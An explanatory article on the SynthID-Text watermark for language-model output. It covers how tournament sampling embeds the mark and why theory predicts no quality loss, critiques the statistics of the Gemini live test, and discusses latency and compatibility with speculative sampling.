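# The live Gemini test of the SynthID-Text watermark by Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues

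## How SynthID-Text marks text, and why theory predicts no loss of quality

SynthID-Text is Google DeepMind's method for watermarking text generated by a large language model. The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and testing for it requires a secret key. It adds no visible signs or hidden characters to the text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in the journal Nature, and reported a live test of it on Gemini, Google's chatbot.

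The live test examined whether a company can watermark its chatbot's text without giving users worse answers. Worse answers are a reasonable worry, because a watermark of this kind has to interfere with how the model picks its words. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and a co-author, said in Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) that a watermark should preserve the text's meaning and quality, work accurately, and run at large scale without much extra computation. The live test bears mainly on the first of these requirements. Users rated watermarked and ordinary responses almost identically, as the mathematics of the method predicts under some conditions.

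Sumanth Dathathri of Google DeepMind is the first of the paper's 24 authors and a corresponding author. He and Kohli led the project together, according to Google DeepMind's post *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, which announced the text watermark for Gemini in May 2024, five months before the Nature paper.

### How a model draws its words

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a next-token distribution, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* (2026), an explainer for non-specialists, describes a made-up model that continues "My favorite fruit is" with probabilities of 65% for mango, 20% for banana, 10% for coconut and 5% for papaya. Over many runs,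 about one answer in five would be banana.

Operators often adjust the distribution before the draw. A temperature setting makes it flatter or sharper, and top-*k* sampling discards all but the *k* most likely tokens. SynthID-Text runs after any adjustments and replaces only the draw, so it does not change the model's training or how the model calculates probabilities.

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) divides watermarks that act at this step into two families. The first raises the probabilities of some tokens at the expense of others. The second leaves the distribution unchanged and puts the mark into the randomness of the draw. SynthID-Text, in its usual configuration, belongs to the second family. It replaces the random numbers of an ordinary draw, which nobody keeps, with numbers that look just as random but that the holder of the key can compute again later.

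### Seed, tournament and score

The scheme has three parts: one makes a seed, one uses the seed to choose a token, and one scores a finished text.

The software makes the seed by feeding the last four tokens and the secret key into a hash function, which turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It then uses the seed to compute a g-value for every token in the vocabulary. In most of the paper's experiments, each g-value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Each round of the next step requires a new, independent set of g-values.

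Dathathri and colleagues call their method for choosing each token Tournament sampling. In a tournament of three rounds, the software draws eight candidates from the next-token distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. The candidate with the higher g-value in each pair advances, and a coin flip settles ties.

Suppose the eight draws for the fruit sentence are four mangoes, two bananas, a coconut and a papaya. In round one, banana and coconut have a g-value of 1, and mango and papaya have 0. One banana beats a mango, the coconut beats a mango, the other banana beats the papaya, and the last two mangoes meet, so one goes through. That leaves two bananas, a coconut and a mango. The g-values change in round two, to 1 for mango and 0 for banana and coconut. The mango beats one banana, and the other banana ties with the coconut and, say, wins the tie-break. In round three, banana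 has 1 and mango has 0, so the model writes "banana", whose g-values over the three rounds were 1, 0 and 1.

To detect the watermark, the software recomputes each token's g-values from the key and the four tokens before it, then averages them over all tokens and rounds. It needs the text and the key but not the language model. Text without the watermark should average about 0.5, because its author picked the words without regard to the g-values, and watermarked text should average more.

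Even a small excess can be conclusive. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose own watermark builds on the tournament, treat the g-values of unwatermarked text as independent coin flips in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*. On that assumption, a 200-token passage scored over 30 rounds gives 6,000 flips, and their average has a standard deviation of about 0.0065. A mean of 0.52 would then be three standard deviations above chance. Dathathri and colleagues replaced the plain average in most of their experiments with a Bayesian score that learns from examples of marked and unmarked text, but it uses the same g-values.

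Those experiments generally use 30 rounds. Actually running such a tournament would require drawing 2³⁰ candidates, just over a billion, for every token generated. The software can instead use a short formula to calculate each possible token's probability of winning directly.

### The formula for one round

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, state the effect of one round with two competitors per match. Write P(w) for the probability the model gives to token w, g(w) for the token's g-value, and G for the total probability of all tokens with g = 1. Then:

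new probability of w = P(w) × (1 + g(w) − G)

The formula comes from counting the ways a token can win. A token with g = 1 beats any opponent with g = 0 and wins half its ties, so its factor is 2 − G. A token with g = 0 can win only if it ties, so its factor is 1 − G.

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. Their g-values can be assigned in four equally likely ways.

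| g(A) | g(B) | G | New probability of A | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The four values for A average to exactly 0.6, the probability the model started with. The same holds for any distribution because g(w) and G both average one half over the possible seeds, so the factor in the formula averages 1. *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* reaches the same conclusion without algebra. If you draw two tokens from the model and toss a coin to decide which to keep, the result has the same distribution as a single draw. In SynthID-Text, the g-values replace the coin in deciding which token to keep.

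Each further round applies the same formula to the previous round's output, with new g-values. The average stays the same, but the spread around it grows. After two rounds, the probability of A can be as high as 0.97 or as low as 0.13, depending on the seed. He and colleagues prove that as the number of rounds increases without limit, the seed comes to determine the token completely, giving A for 60% of seeds and B for the other 40%.

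The watermark sharply changes the model's probabilities at nearly every step where the model has a real choice, but on average it leaves them unchanged. Whether this counts as harm depends on which of these two facts matters to the reader. A reader sees one token at each position, and some random number had to determine which one. Ordinary pseudorandom generators also fix every draw once the seed is known, and nobody regards that as damage to the text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), published when the company adopted a version of SynthID-Text for its own models, compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die.

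No step in the procedure checks whether the candidate words are equally good, though people often describe the watermark as choosing among equally good words. If the model gives a wrong date a 5% probability, one round can raise that to 9.75% or cut it to 0.25%, depending on the seed. Averaged over all seeds, the probability is still 5%, so the theory predicts that the model will make the same mistakes as often as it would without the watermark.

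### Where the mark is weak, and how to make it stronger

A match in the tournament can add to the watermark only when its two candidates differ. If both are the same token, that token wins whatever its g-value, which is as likely to be 0 as 1. Low-entropy text, where the model is nearly certain of each next token, therefore has only a weak watermark.

The winner of a match has g = 1 with probability 0.75 if the two candidates are different tokens, and 0.5 if they are the same token. In the 0.6 and 0.4 example, the candidates are the same 52% of the time, and the winner's expected g-value is 0.62. If one token has 99% of the probability, the expected value falls to about 0.505, barely above chance. Google DeepMind says the watermark works less well on prompts such as asking for the capital of France or the recitation of a Wordsworth poem. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models tend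 to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can reduce entropy further.

Each round also leaves less entropy for the next. In the two-token example, the chance that two candidates match rises from 52% to about 58% after one round, so the second round contributes slightly less evidence than the first. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves more generally that when a watermark stacks several distortion-free layers, each further layer adds less detectability. The early rounds are still well worth having. In one test cited by *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking*, the detector found 4% of watermarked 100-token passages with one round and 88% with 28.

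An operator can strengthen the mark by putting more than two competitors in each match. Dathathri and colleagues call this configuration distortionary because it changes how often the model picks each token on average. In the two-token example with three competitors, A wins with probability 0.936 when only A has g = 1, 0.216 when only B does, and 0.6 in each of the two tied cases. The average is 0.588, so the model picks A slightly less often than its original probability of 0.6. The winner's expected g-value rises from 0.62 to 0.68, which makes the mark easier to find. The live test on Gemini used two competitors, for which the average equals the model's original probability.

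### What "non-distortionary" covers

The result so far applies to a single token. Researchers had used "non-distortionary" and similar words for several different guarantees, and Dathathri and colleagues ordered these guarantees from weakest to strongest.

Single-token non-distortion, the property in the table above, means that each token has the probability the model gave it, averaged over seeds. Single-sequence non-distortion extends this to a whole response. For any prompt and any possible response, the probability that the watermarked system writes exactly that response, averaged over keys, equals the model's own probability of writing it. The strongest guarantee covers a series of *K* responses. The probability of producing all *K*, averaged over keys, equals the product of the model's ordinary probabilities for each response.

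The weak guarantee does not imply the stronger ones, because seeds can repeat. Suppose the choice between A and B comes up twice in one response after the same four tokens. The seed and the tilt are then the same both times. Each choice on its own still gives A 60% of the time on average, but the two choices now tend to match. With one round, they match with probability 0.58, compared with 0.52 for independent draws, and with many rounds a match becomes nearly certain. Earlier researchers had seen this kind of repeated bias lead models to write the same phrase over and over in long texts.

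The remedy is repeated context masking, which Dathathri and colleagues adopted from earlier work. While generating a response, the software lists the four-token contexts in which it has already applied the watermark. When a context recurs, it skips the tournament and draws the next token as usual, so it never watermarks with the same seed twice in a response. Dathathri and colleagues prove that this extends the guarantee from a single token to a single sequence. If the software keeps the list over the last *K* responses, the guarantee extends to *K* responses.

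With a longer list, the software must store and search more contexts. It also leaves more tokens unmarked, which makes detection harder. Dathathri and colleagues therefore chose a list that lasts for one response. They call this configuration "non-distortionary SynthID-Text" and tested it on Gemini.

A known side effect of the watermark is that two answers to the same prompt are more alike than they would be without it, at least until their wording, and therefore their seeds, diverge. Both answers start from the same last four tokens, which produce the same seed, so the watermark tilts the opening choice the same way in both. The guarantee of no quality loss still holds for each answer taken alone, but someone who asks for ten slogans in ten separate requests may notice less variety.

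The main alternative, Gumbel sampling, goes back to a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Its seed fully determines the token, so the same prompt and key always lead to the same choice, as *MirrorMark* (2026) points out. SynthID-Text's tournament keeps some chance in the result when it has a finite number of rounds. In their own comparison, Dathathri and colleagues found that both methods reduced the variety between responses, but SynthID-Text reduced it less for a given level of detectability.

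### From the theorem to a working chatbot

Under single-sequence non-distortion, the watermarked system produces each response with the same probability as the unwatermarked model, averaged over keys. If a judge rated every possible response, the average rating would therefore be the same with or without the watermark. This holds for any measure of quality, including accuracy, style or something nobody has thought to measure, as long as the judge looks at one response at a time.

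The theorem's guarantee holds on average over all possible keys, but a company that deploys the watermark uses a particular key. Under that key, each four-token context has one fixed set of g-values. If thousands of answers begin with the same stock phrase, the watermark tilts the next word in the same direction for all those users. There is good reason to expect the helpful and unhelpful tilts to cancel almost entirely under a typical key, because a response of several hundred tokens passes through many contexts and the g-values have no connection with meaning. But the theorem sets no limit on how much an unlucky key could change quality.

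The proof also assumes that the software correctly implements the algorithm. The hash function has to behave like a source of random numbers, the g-values of different rounds have to be independent, and the mask has to catch every repeated context. A production system adds the complication of speculative sampling, which speeds up generation by having a small model propose tokens for a large one to check. A fault in any of these could shift the text away from the model's distribution while leaving the watermark detectable, so good detection results are not evidence that quality is preserved. Testing whether the actual key and code preserve quality requires comparing answers generated with and without the watermark.

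## The live experiment on 20 million Gemini responses

Google tested the watermark on Gemini by sending a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equivalent number to an unwatermarked one. Users could already give any response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the experiment used those ratings as feedback. Dathathri and colleagues analysed approximately 20 million responses, about 10 million from each model.

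Dathathri and colleagues compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, each calculated as a share of all ratings. Responses that nobody rated don't count towards either rate.

With the watermark, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that the difference in human-judged quality and usefulness was negligible across a wide variety of real conversations.

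Dathathri and colleagues report that Google put the watermark into general use in Gemini after the experiment and because of its result. Axios mentioned the watermark's integration into Gemini before the 20 million responses, which could easily lead readers to think that general use came first. When Google DeepMind announced the text watermark in May 2024, it said the method did not affect the "quality, accuracy, creativity or speed" of generation. The live experiment tested quality as users perceived it, but did not measure accuracy or creativity separately.

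### Gaps in the published result

The two figures are not quite consistent. Every rating is either a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, so the two rates add up to 100%, and if one rises by 0.01 percentage points, the other must fall by the same amount. Rounding could explain the mismatch if the real difference was very close to 0.015 points and one figure was rounded down and the other up. The percentages might also be relative changes. If two thirds of ratings were positive, for example, a shift of 0.0067 points would be 0.01% of the thumbs-up rate and 0.02% of the thumbs-down rate. Either way, the difference is tiny.

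The main article leaves out other, more important details, including the number of ratings and the share that were positive. It reports that both differences were well within the 95% confidence intervals but does not give the width of those intervals. It also omits the dates of the experiment, the version of Gemini and any results by language or type of task.

### Why the number of ratings matters most

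Unrated responses don't count toward either rate, so the experiment's precision depends on how many ratings users gave. The 20 million responses could have produced a few million ratings or only twenty thousand.

Figures from other chatbots suggest that ratings are rare. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 Google software developers for nine weeks as they used an internal coding assistant with the same two buttons. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found hearts on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. Gemini users may rate responses more or less often.

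A standard formula shows how much the number of ratings matters. If each arm has *n* ratings and a share *p* of them are positive, the 95% confidence interval on the difference between the two thumbs-up rates extends in each direction by about:

1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

The table applies this to 10 million responses per arm. It is only illustrative and assumes that 80% of ratings are positive, that ratings are independent of each other, and that users rate the share of responses in the first column. The last column gives the smallest real difference that the experiment would detect four times out of five.

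| Share of responses rated | Ratings per arm | 95% interval (percentage points) | Real difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000,000 | ±0.035 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 100,000 | ±0.35 | 0.5 |
| 0.6% | 60,000 | ±0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | ±1.1 | 1.6 |

If users rated 1% of responses, the experiment would probably have detected a drop of half a percentage point in the thumbs-up rate, or one rating in 200 changing from positive to negative. If they rated 0.1%, it could easily have missed a drop of a full percentage point.

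The first row also shows that a difference of 0.01 points was bound to be "statistically insignificant". Even if users had rated every response, the interval would have been more than three times as wide as the difference. A difference that small would have needed more than 100 million ratings per arm to be significant.

The 0.01-point gap is also an unreliable estimate of the watermark's effect, because even two identical models would normally get slightly different ratings by chance. With 100,000 ratings per arm, their thumbs-up rates would differ by more than 0.12 points about half the time. A gap of 0.01 would then be partly luck, and repeating the experiment would probably give a larger one in either direction. The small gap is weak evidence that Google had many more ratings than this, but it doesn't show how many.

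### An undetected difference and a demonstrated equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two models are equally good and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Too few ratings rarely provide enough evidence to reject it, so when the watermark does some harm, a small or noisy experiment is more likely than a large, careful one to find "no significant difference".

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and they claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval falls inside that limit. *Watermarks Without Verification*, which tests the public version of SynthID-Text on open models, set its limits before running any tests: the watermark would count as harmless if a judge preferred the watermarked answer between 45% and 55% of the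 time, and if the share of programs that worked changed by no more than five percentage points.

Suppose Google had set a limit of half a percentage point in either direction on the change in the thumbs-up rate. If users rated 1% of responses, the interval would run from about −0.34 to +0.36, and the watermark would pass. If they rated 0.1%, it would run from about −1.1 to +1.1, and the result would be inconclusive. The difference would be insignificant in both cases, as the published statement says.

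Dathathri and colleagues do not report a limit of this kind. Their word "negligible" may well be right, and if they had hundreds of thousands of ratings, their intervals would support it, but readers need the width of those intervals to check. In a press summary, Nature Asia (2024) was more cautious, describing the results as "suggesting" that the watermark did not reduce quality.

An overall average can also hide harm to one kind of task. Suppose coding answers received 5% of all ratings and the watermark lowered their thumbs-up rate by five points. The overall rate would fall by only 0.25 points, less than the ±0.35 in the table's second row. Results by task and language would help reveal such harm, although each group would have fewer ratings and so a wider interval.

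### What thumbs can miss

Each user in the experiment saw one answer and could react to it, but was not asked to compare watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Axios reported that users "didn't notice a difference" between the two, but they had no chance to notice one. Someone who would slightly prefer one wording when shown both may give either a thumbs-up when it appears alone.

Ratings also depend on what users perceive. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or frustrated by a correct one they do not understand. If a fault in the watermarking code made Gemini get slightly more dates wrong, most users who received a wrong date would not know, and the ratings might hardly change.

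Han and colleagues trained models to attract heart reactions and saw how far reactions can drift from quality. In a live test at Meta, the model trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, while scores for helpfulness and safety had fallen in offline checks. Models trained too far in this way ended their messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Reactions were clearly sensitive to tone, but there is less reason to trust them as a measure of correctness.

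Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a poor way to detect the watermark's one acknowledged side effect, that separate answers to the same prompt become more alike. A user who asks for several alternatives and finds them repetitive has no button for rating the set. Dathathri and colleagues say that queries were routed at random, whereas Han and colleagues assigned each user to one model. If Gemini chose a model afresh for each query, one person's repeated requests could have gone to both models, making any loss of variety even harder to detect. It would also have hidden effects that build up over weeks of use, such as boredom with familiar phrasing.

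Ratings leave out the people who never give one. Nam and colleagues looked for praise and complaints in what developers typed next, and found one or the other in about 8% of turns (7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times as often as they found a rating. Developers expressed most of their dissatisfaction in the conversation rather than through the rating buttons. Ratings may also come mainly from certain kinds of conversation. The hearts at Meta clustered in personal writing, recommendations and chats in which people bonded with the AI, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

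Random assignment solves part of this problem. It should spread the people who like to rate, and the topics they like to rate, evenly over the two arms, so their habits cannot by themselves create or hide a difference among raters. But the result may not apply to people who do not rate. Also, because the thumbs-up rate is a share of ratings, it would not change if the watermark reduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by the same proportion. Dathathri and colleagues could have checked for this by comparing the total number of ratings in the two arms, but the main article does not report those totals.

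### What the live setting adds

These limits apply mostly to small or hidden effects, since large ones would have been hard to miss. For example, the production code might have let the watermark reuse seeds within a response, causing long answers to repeat themselves. If that had turned one rating in 50 from a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down, the thumbs-up rate would have fallen by two percentage points. The experiment would very probably have detected that fall, even with only 0.1% of responses rated.

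The experiment also went beyond the theorem because it tested the key and code that Google was actually running. Apart from the watermark, the two groups of queries should have differed only by chance, because they were randomly assigned. Comparing ratings before and after a launch would have mixed the watermark's effect with the effects of every other change to Gemini and its users.

The prompts also came from real users, who asked Gemini for what they needed in their own words and had a stake in the answer that a paid rater does not have. No laboratory study comes close to 20 million responses, and at that scale rare faults that appear only with unusual prompts are more likely to turn up, provided that someone rates the response. Dathathri and colleagues believe theirs was the first systematic study of a watermark within a large production system.

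### The side-by-side study and the automatic checks

Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that outsiders can repeat, unlike the Gemini one. It used Gemma 7B-IT, a much smaller Google model that anyone can download. The researchers gave the model 3,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of English questions that call for an explanation of several sentences, and generated answers with and without the watermark. Raters then compared the two answers to a question side by side on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality.

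The raters showed no significant preference on any of the five aspects in either of two analyses. Dathathri and colleagues ran both because many comparisons of this kind end in a tie. One analysis kept the ties as a third outcome. The other dropped them and repeatedly resampled the data to estimate how much the balance of the remaining preferences would vary.

This design makes up for several weaknesses of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The raters saw both answers, so they could register a slight preference. They also judged correctness separately, although a rater who does not know the subject can still miss a subtle error. Comparing two answers to the same question removes much of the noise caused by users asking different things. Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content* describes the raters as a small group, and the number of questions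 also limits the study's precision. If each question produced one verdict and half the verdicts were ties, the 95% interval on the share preferring the watermarked answer would be about ±2.5 percentage points, so a real preference of 51 to 49 against the watermark would usually go undetected.

The study's greatest advantage is that its evaluation data are public, in Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* (2024), the code repository that accompanies the paper. Anyone who thinks "no significant difference" is too weak a claim can choose the largest difference they would accept and run an equivalence test on the data. The result would apply to Gemma answering English questions, though, not to Gemini. Google DeepMind also says the repository's code is a reference version not meant for production, so this study provides little evidence about whether Google's production software works correctly.

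Dathathri and colleagues also ran automatic checks on several models. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. It should rise if the watermark pushes a model towards unlikely words. They also ran standard benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that test what a model can do. They found no significant difference in perplexity or benchmark results.

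Perplexity can reveal shifts in wording too small for any user to bother rating, but a fluent false sentence may score as well as a true one. Benchmarks score answers by a fixed standard, so they can catch some of the errors that users overlook. They are less informative on low-entropy answers, where one would expect equal scores even if the watermark does harm elsewhere.

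## Keeping the watermark fast enough for production

The live experiment's ratings concern the quality of Gemini's answers, but a company also needs the answers to arrive quickly, and a watermark can delay them. Choosing each token by tournament takes longer than an ordinary random draw, though the delay is small in well-written software. The watermark can also interfere with speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. This interference is harder to avoid, and researchers were still publishing ways around it in October 2026.

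### The time a tournament takes

Dathathri and colleagues timed Gemma 7B-IT on four of Google's TPU v5e chips. The model took 15.527 milliseconds per token without a watermark and 15.615 with SynthID-Text's 30-round tournament, an increase of 0.57%. Gumbel sampling added 0.26%, and Soft Red List, an older watermark that favors a secret, changing part of the vocabulary, added 0.28%. A 500-token answer that normally takes 7.8 seconds would take about 0.04 seconds longer with SynthID-Text.

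The tournament is slower than the other two because each of its 30 rounds recalculates the probabilities from the previous round. But this work starts only after the model has produced its next-token distribution, so the amount depends on the number of rounds and candidate tokens, not on the size of the model. If a larger model took ten times as long per token, the same 0.088 milliseconds would add less than 0.06% to that time.

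An outside benchmark found longer delays. In *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, Ceppi and Sanchez (2026) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed a rival watermark and tested it against Google's public reference code for SynthID-Text, using the model Qwen2-7B on one consumer graphics card. Their watermarking step alone was two to three times as fast as SynthID-Text's. In full runs of 128 tokens per request, SynthID-Text added 80 to 148 milliseconds, or 0.6% to 4.4% of the total time. That is roughly 0.6 to 1.2 milliseconds per token, around ten times Google's figure.

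The rival's speed advantage depended on how many requests the card handled at once. With 64 requests, SynthID-Text added 136 milliseconds and the rival added 21, but with 256 requests they added 80 and 76. The rival raises the probabilities of some tokens, so unlike SynthID-Text, it isn't guaranteed to leave the distribution unchanged on average.

Research code can be slower still. In tests by He and colleagues, Gemma 7B took about 41 milliseconds per token with the tournament and 29 with Gumbel sampling. The delay evidently depends heavily on the software and hardware. Google's 0.57% is probably a better guide to what a careful production team can achieve, although it too comes from a model much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Anthropic gives no figure for its version of the method, but says the effect on speed is negligible and that serving the model costs the same, because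 the watermark produces no extra tokens.

### How speculative sampling works

A large model normally runs once for every token, and each run must wait for the token before it, which leaves much of the hardware's capacity idle. Speculative sampling uses this spare capacity. A small draft model proposes several tokens in a row, and the large target model then computes its own probabilities for all those positions in a single run.

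The software checks the proposals in order. Write P(w) for the target's probability of token w and Q(w) for the draft's. The software accepts a proposed token with probability:

min(1, P(w) / Q(w))

Speculative sampling always keeps a proposed token if the target model assigns it at least as high a probability as the draft model did, and sometimes rejects it if the target's probability is lower. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model proposes too rarely, in proportion to P(w) − Q(w), the target's probability minus the draft's. If it accepts every proposal, it draws one extra token from the target model.

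Suppose the target model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The software accepts a proposed A with probability 0.75 and always accepts a proposed B, so the acceptance rate is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The other 20% of the time, it rejects an A and writes B instead. A therefore appears with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4, the same as when sampling from the target model alone.

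The speed gain depends on the acceptance rate. If the draft model proposes three tokens at a time and the software accepts each with probability 0.8, one run of the target model yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 tokens on average, or about 2.95. At an acceptance rate of 0.75, the average falls by more than 7%, to 2.73. A watermark that lowered acceptance by five percentage points would therefore slow generation by far more than the 0.57% that Google measured for the tournament.

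### Google's two algorithms

Dathathri and colleagues knew of no earlier work on combining a watermark with speculative sampling, so they proposed two algorithms. The high-detectability version keeps the full watermark but may slow generation, while the fast version keeps the acceptance rate for draft tokens but may make the watermark harder to detect. Both need the draft model to apply the watermark when it samples tokens, since most of the final text may come from that model.

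In the fast version, the acceptance test uses the original P and Q, without the watermark. The table shows the example above with a one-round tournament applied to the draft's choice. The last column gives the probability of A if the target had generated the token alone, with the same watermark.

| g(A) | g(B) | Draft proposes A | Acceptance rate | Final token is A | Final token is A, target alone |
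|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The acceptance rate varies with the seed but averages 0.8, the same as without a watermark. The average is unchanged for any pair of models because the chance of accepting a given token is fixed and the draft model still proposes each token with its original probability on average. This argument requires a non-distortionary watermark, so it does not cover tournaments with more than two competitors in each match.

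The final text also keeps the target's probabilities, since A's probability still averages 0.6. But the seed now moves it only between 0.48 and 0.72, instead of 0.36 and 0.84. The expected g-value of the final token falls from 0.62 to 0.56, so its excess over chance is half as large. A detector that averages g-values would need about four times as many tokens to be equally reliable.

Replacement tokens cause the loss. In the method He and colleagues describe, the software chooses them with a second, independent seed. Reusing the draft's seed would distort the text, because rejections are more common under some seeds than others. In this example, the replacement is always B, so the second seed does not affect the choice. With more candidates, replacements can carry a watermark, but the detector cannot distinguish them from draft tokens.

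Google's learned Bayesian detector partly makes up for this by computing g-values under both seeds and weighting them by how often the target accepts draft tokens overall. If the target usually accepts about two thirds of them, the detector gives the draft's seed two thirds of the weight at every position. Each token therefore still contributes g-values from a seed that wasn't used to generate it.

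The high-detectability version also watermarks the target's distribution and runs the acceptance test on the two watermarked distributions. Each token then has the same probabilities as if the watermarked target had generated it alone. In the two-token example, the average acceptance rate happens to stay at 0.8 if both models use the same seed.

With three tokens, watermarking both models can lower the acceptance rate. Suppose the target model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the draft model gives A and C 0.5 each. Only A can be accepted, and the acceptance rate without the watermark is 0.5. After a one-round tournament in each model, A's probability depends on how its g-value compares with B's in the target and with C's in the draft. The smaller of these two probabilities limits acceptance, and it averages 0.44.

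### What Google tested and what Gemini runs

Dathathri and colleagues tested the fast version with Gemma 7B-IT as the target and the smaller Gemma 2B-IT as the draft, which proposed three tokens at a time. The acceptance rate, and therefore the overall speed, was very similar with and without the watermark. They expect the same result for any non-distortionary watermark.

He and colleagues later published figures for Gemma models of the same two sizes. Their method differs from Google's but also keeps the original P and Q in the acceptance test. With three proposals at a time, each run of the target yielded 2.911 tokens with SynthID-Text and 2.914 without a watermark, well within the margin of error. Yet the average time per token was 36 milliseconds with the watermark and 24 without. He and colleagues did not investigate why only the time changed, but they note that it includes the watermarking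 itself and switching between models on one graphics card. Slow tournament code can therefore slow generation even if the acceptance rate stays the same.

None of this was part of the live Gemini experiment, for which the Nature article reports only user ratings. The article doesn't give acceptance rates or response times for Gemini, or state whether Gemini uses either of the two algorithms. It recommends the fast version where speed matters in production, and Google DeepMind (2024) promised that the watermark would not compromise speed. Both statements make the fast version the more likely choice, but neither confirms that Gemini uses it.

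The choice of algorithm should not affect the quality of the answers, since both algorithms preserve the target model's probabilities on average, but it does affect detection. If Gemini uses the fast version, published detection rates for text that a single model wrote token by token may be too high for Gemini's text.

### A proven conflict, and a way around it

Zhengmian Hu and Heng Huang proved in 2024 that no method can guarantee both full watermark strength and the highest possible acceptance rate. A paper by He and colleagues restates the theorem and notes that it defines strength strictly. A method keeps full strength only if, for every seed, the final token has exactly the probabilities that the watermark would have given it without speculative sampling. Any departure counts as failure, even if the text remains easy to detect. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee that covers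 all pairs of models, so there can be particular cases with no conflict, such as the two-token example.

He and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no definition with a quantity. They measure how far the seed moves the token's probabilities away from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, averaged over seeds. For a non-distortionary watermark, this equals the entropy that knowing the seed removes:

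strength = entropy of P − average entropy once the seed is known

An ideal detector needs fewer tokens as the watermark's strength increases. Strength cannot exceed the entropy of P, and it reaches that limit only when the seed fully determines the token, as in Gumbel sampling or a tournament with unlimited rounds.

In the two-token example, the limit is 0.67 in natural-logarithm units. The fast version reaches only 0.22, even with unlimited rounds. With unlimited rounds, the seed fully determines the draft's proposal, but when the proposal is A, the software still randomly keeps it or replaces it with B, and nobody can reconstruct that choice later.

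He and colleagues therefore make the acceptance decision pseudorandom too. The software computes the number that decides each acceptance from the secret key instead of drawing it at random. Averaged over keys, A still has a probability of 0.6 and the acceptance rate is still 0.8, but the key now determines the whole outcome, so the strength rises to the full 0.67. This is consistent with Hu and Huang's result. The final token depends on the key as strongly as the token that the target's own watermark would have chosen, but the two may differ for a given key, which fails Hu and Huang's definition.

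The proof assumes a watermark of maximum strength, which a 30-round tournament only approximates. The theory also leaves out that a real detector does not have P and Q. Without them, the detector can recompute the number that decided each acceptance but cannot determine which numbers led to a rejection. For SynthID-Text, He and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate this from the number and the g-values. For Gumbel sampling, they used a single cutoff on the number, chosen by trying 100 values on training texts. Both detectors found more watermarked text than detectors that, like Google's, rely only on the average acceptance rate. On 200-token passages, they came close to an ideal detector given the seed that produced each token.

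### Newer methods and their measured gains

In *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026) use the target's watermark to select every token. The draft affects only the number of tokens produced per run, which continues as long as the target's token is among the draft's proposals. With one proposal per position, this lowers the acceptance rate somewhat, so their main method uses several. For the two-token example, their formula guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 0.71 with two proposals and 0.90 with four. Hu and Huang's theorem still holds for any fixed number of proposals.

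They tested the method on news summaries, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the target and a 0.5-billion-parameter one as the draft. Increasing the proposals per position from two to eight raised the yield by 22%, from 2.80 to 3.41 tokens per run. Generation speed rose by only 16% because extra proposals take time to produce and check. The watermark was equally strong throughout.

Detection with Liu and colleagues' method also depended less on the draft model, which an operator may want to replace without retraining its detector. When they swapped the draft model in the single-proposal version, the detection rate changed by less than one percentage point, compared with 6 to 11 points for He and colleagues' pseudorandom acceptance and 12 to 22 points for Hu and Huang's method for keeping acceptance high.

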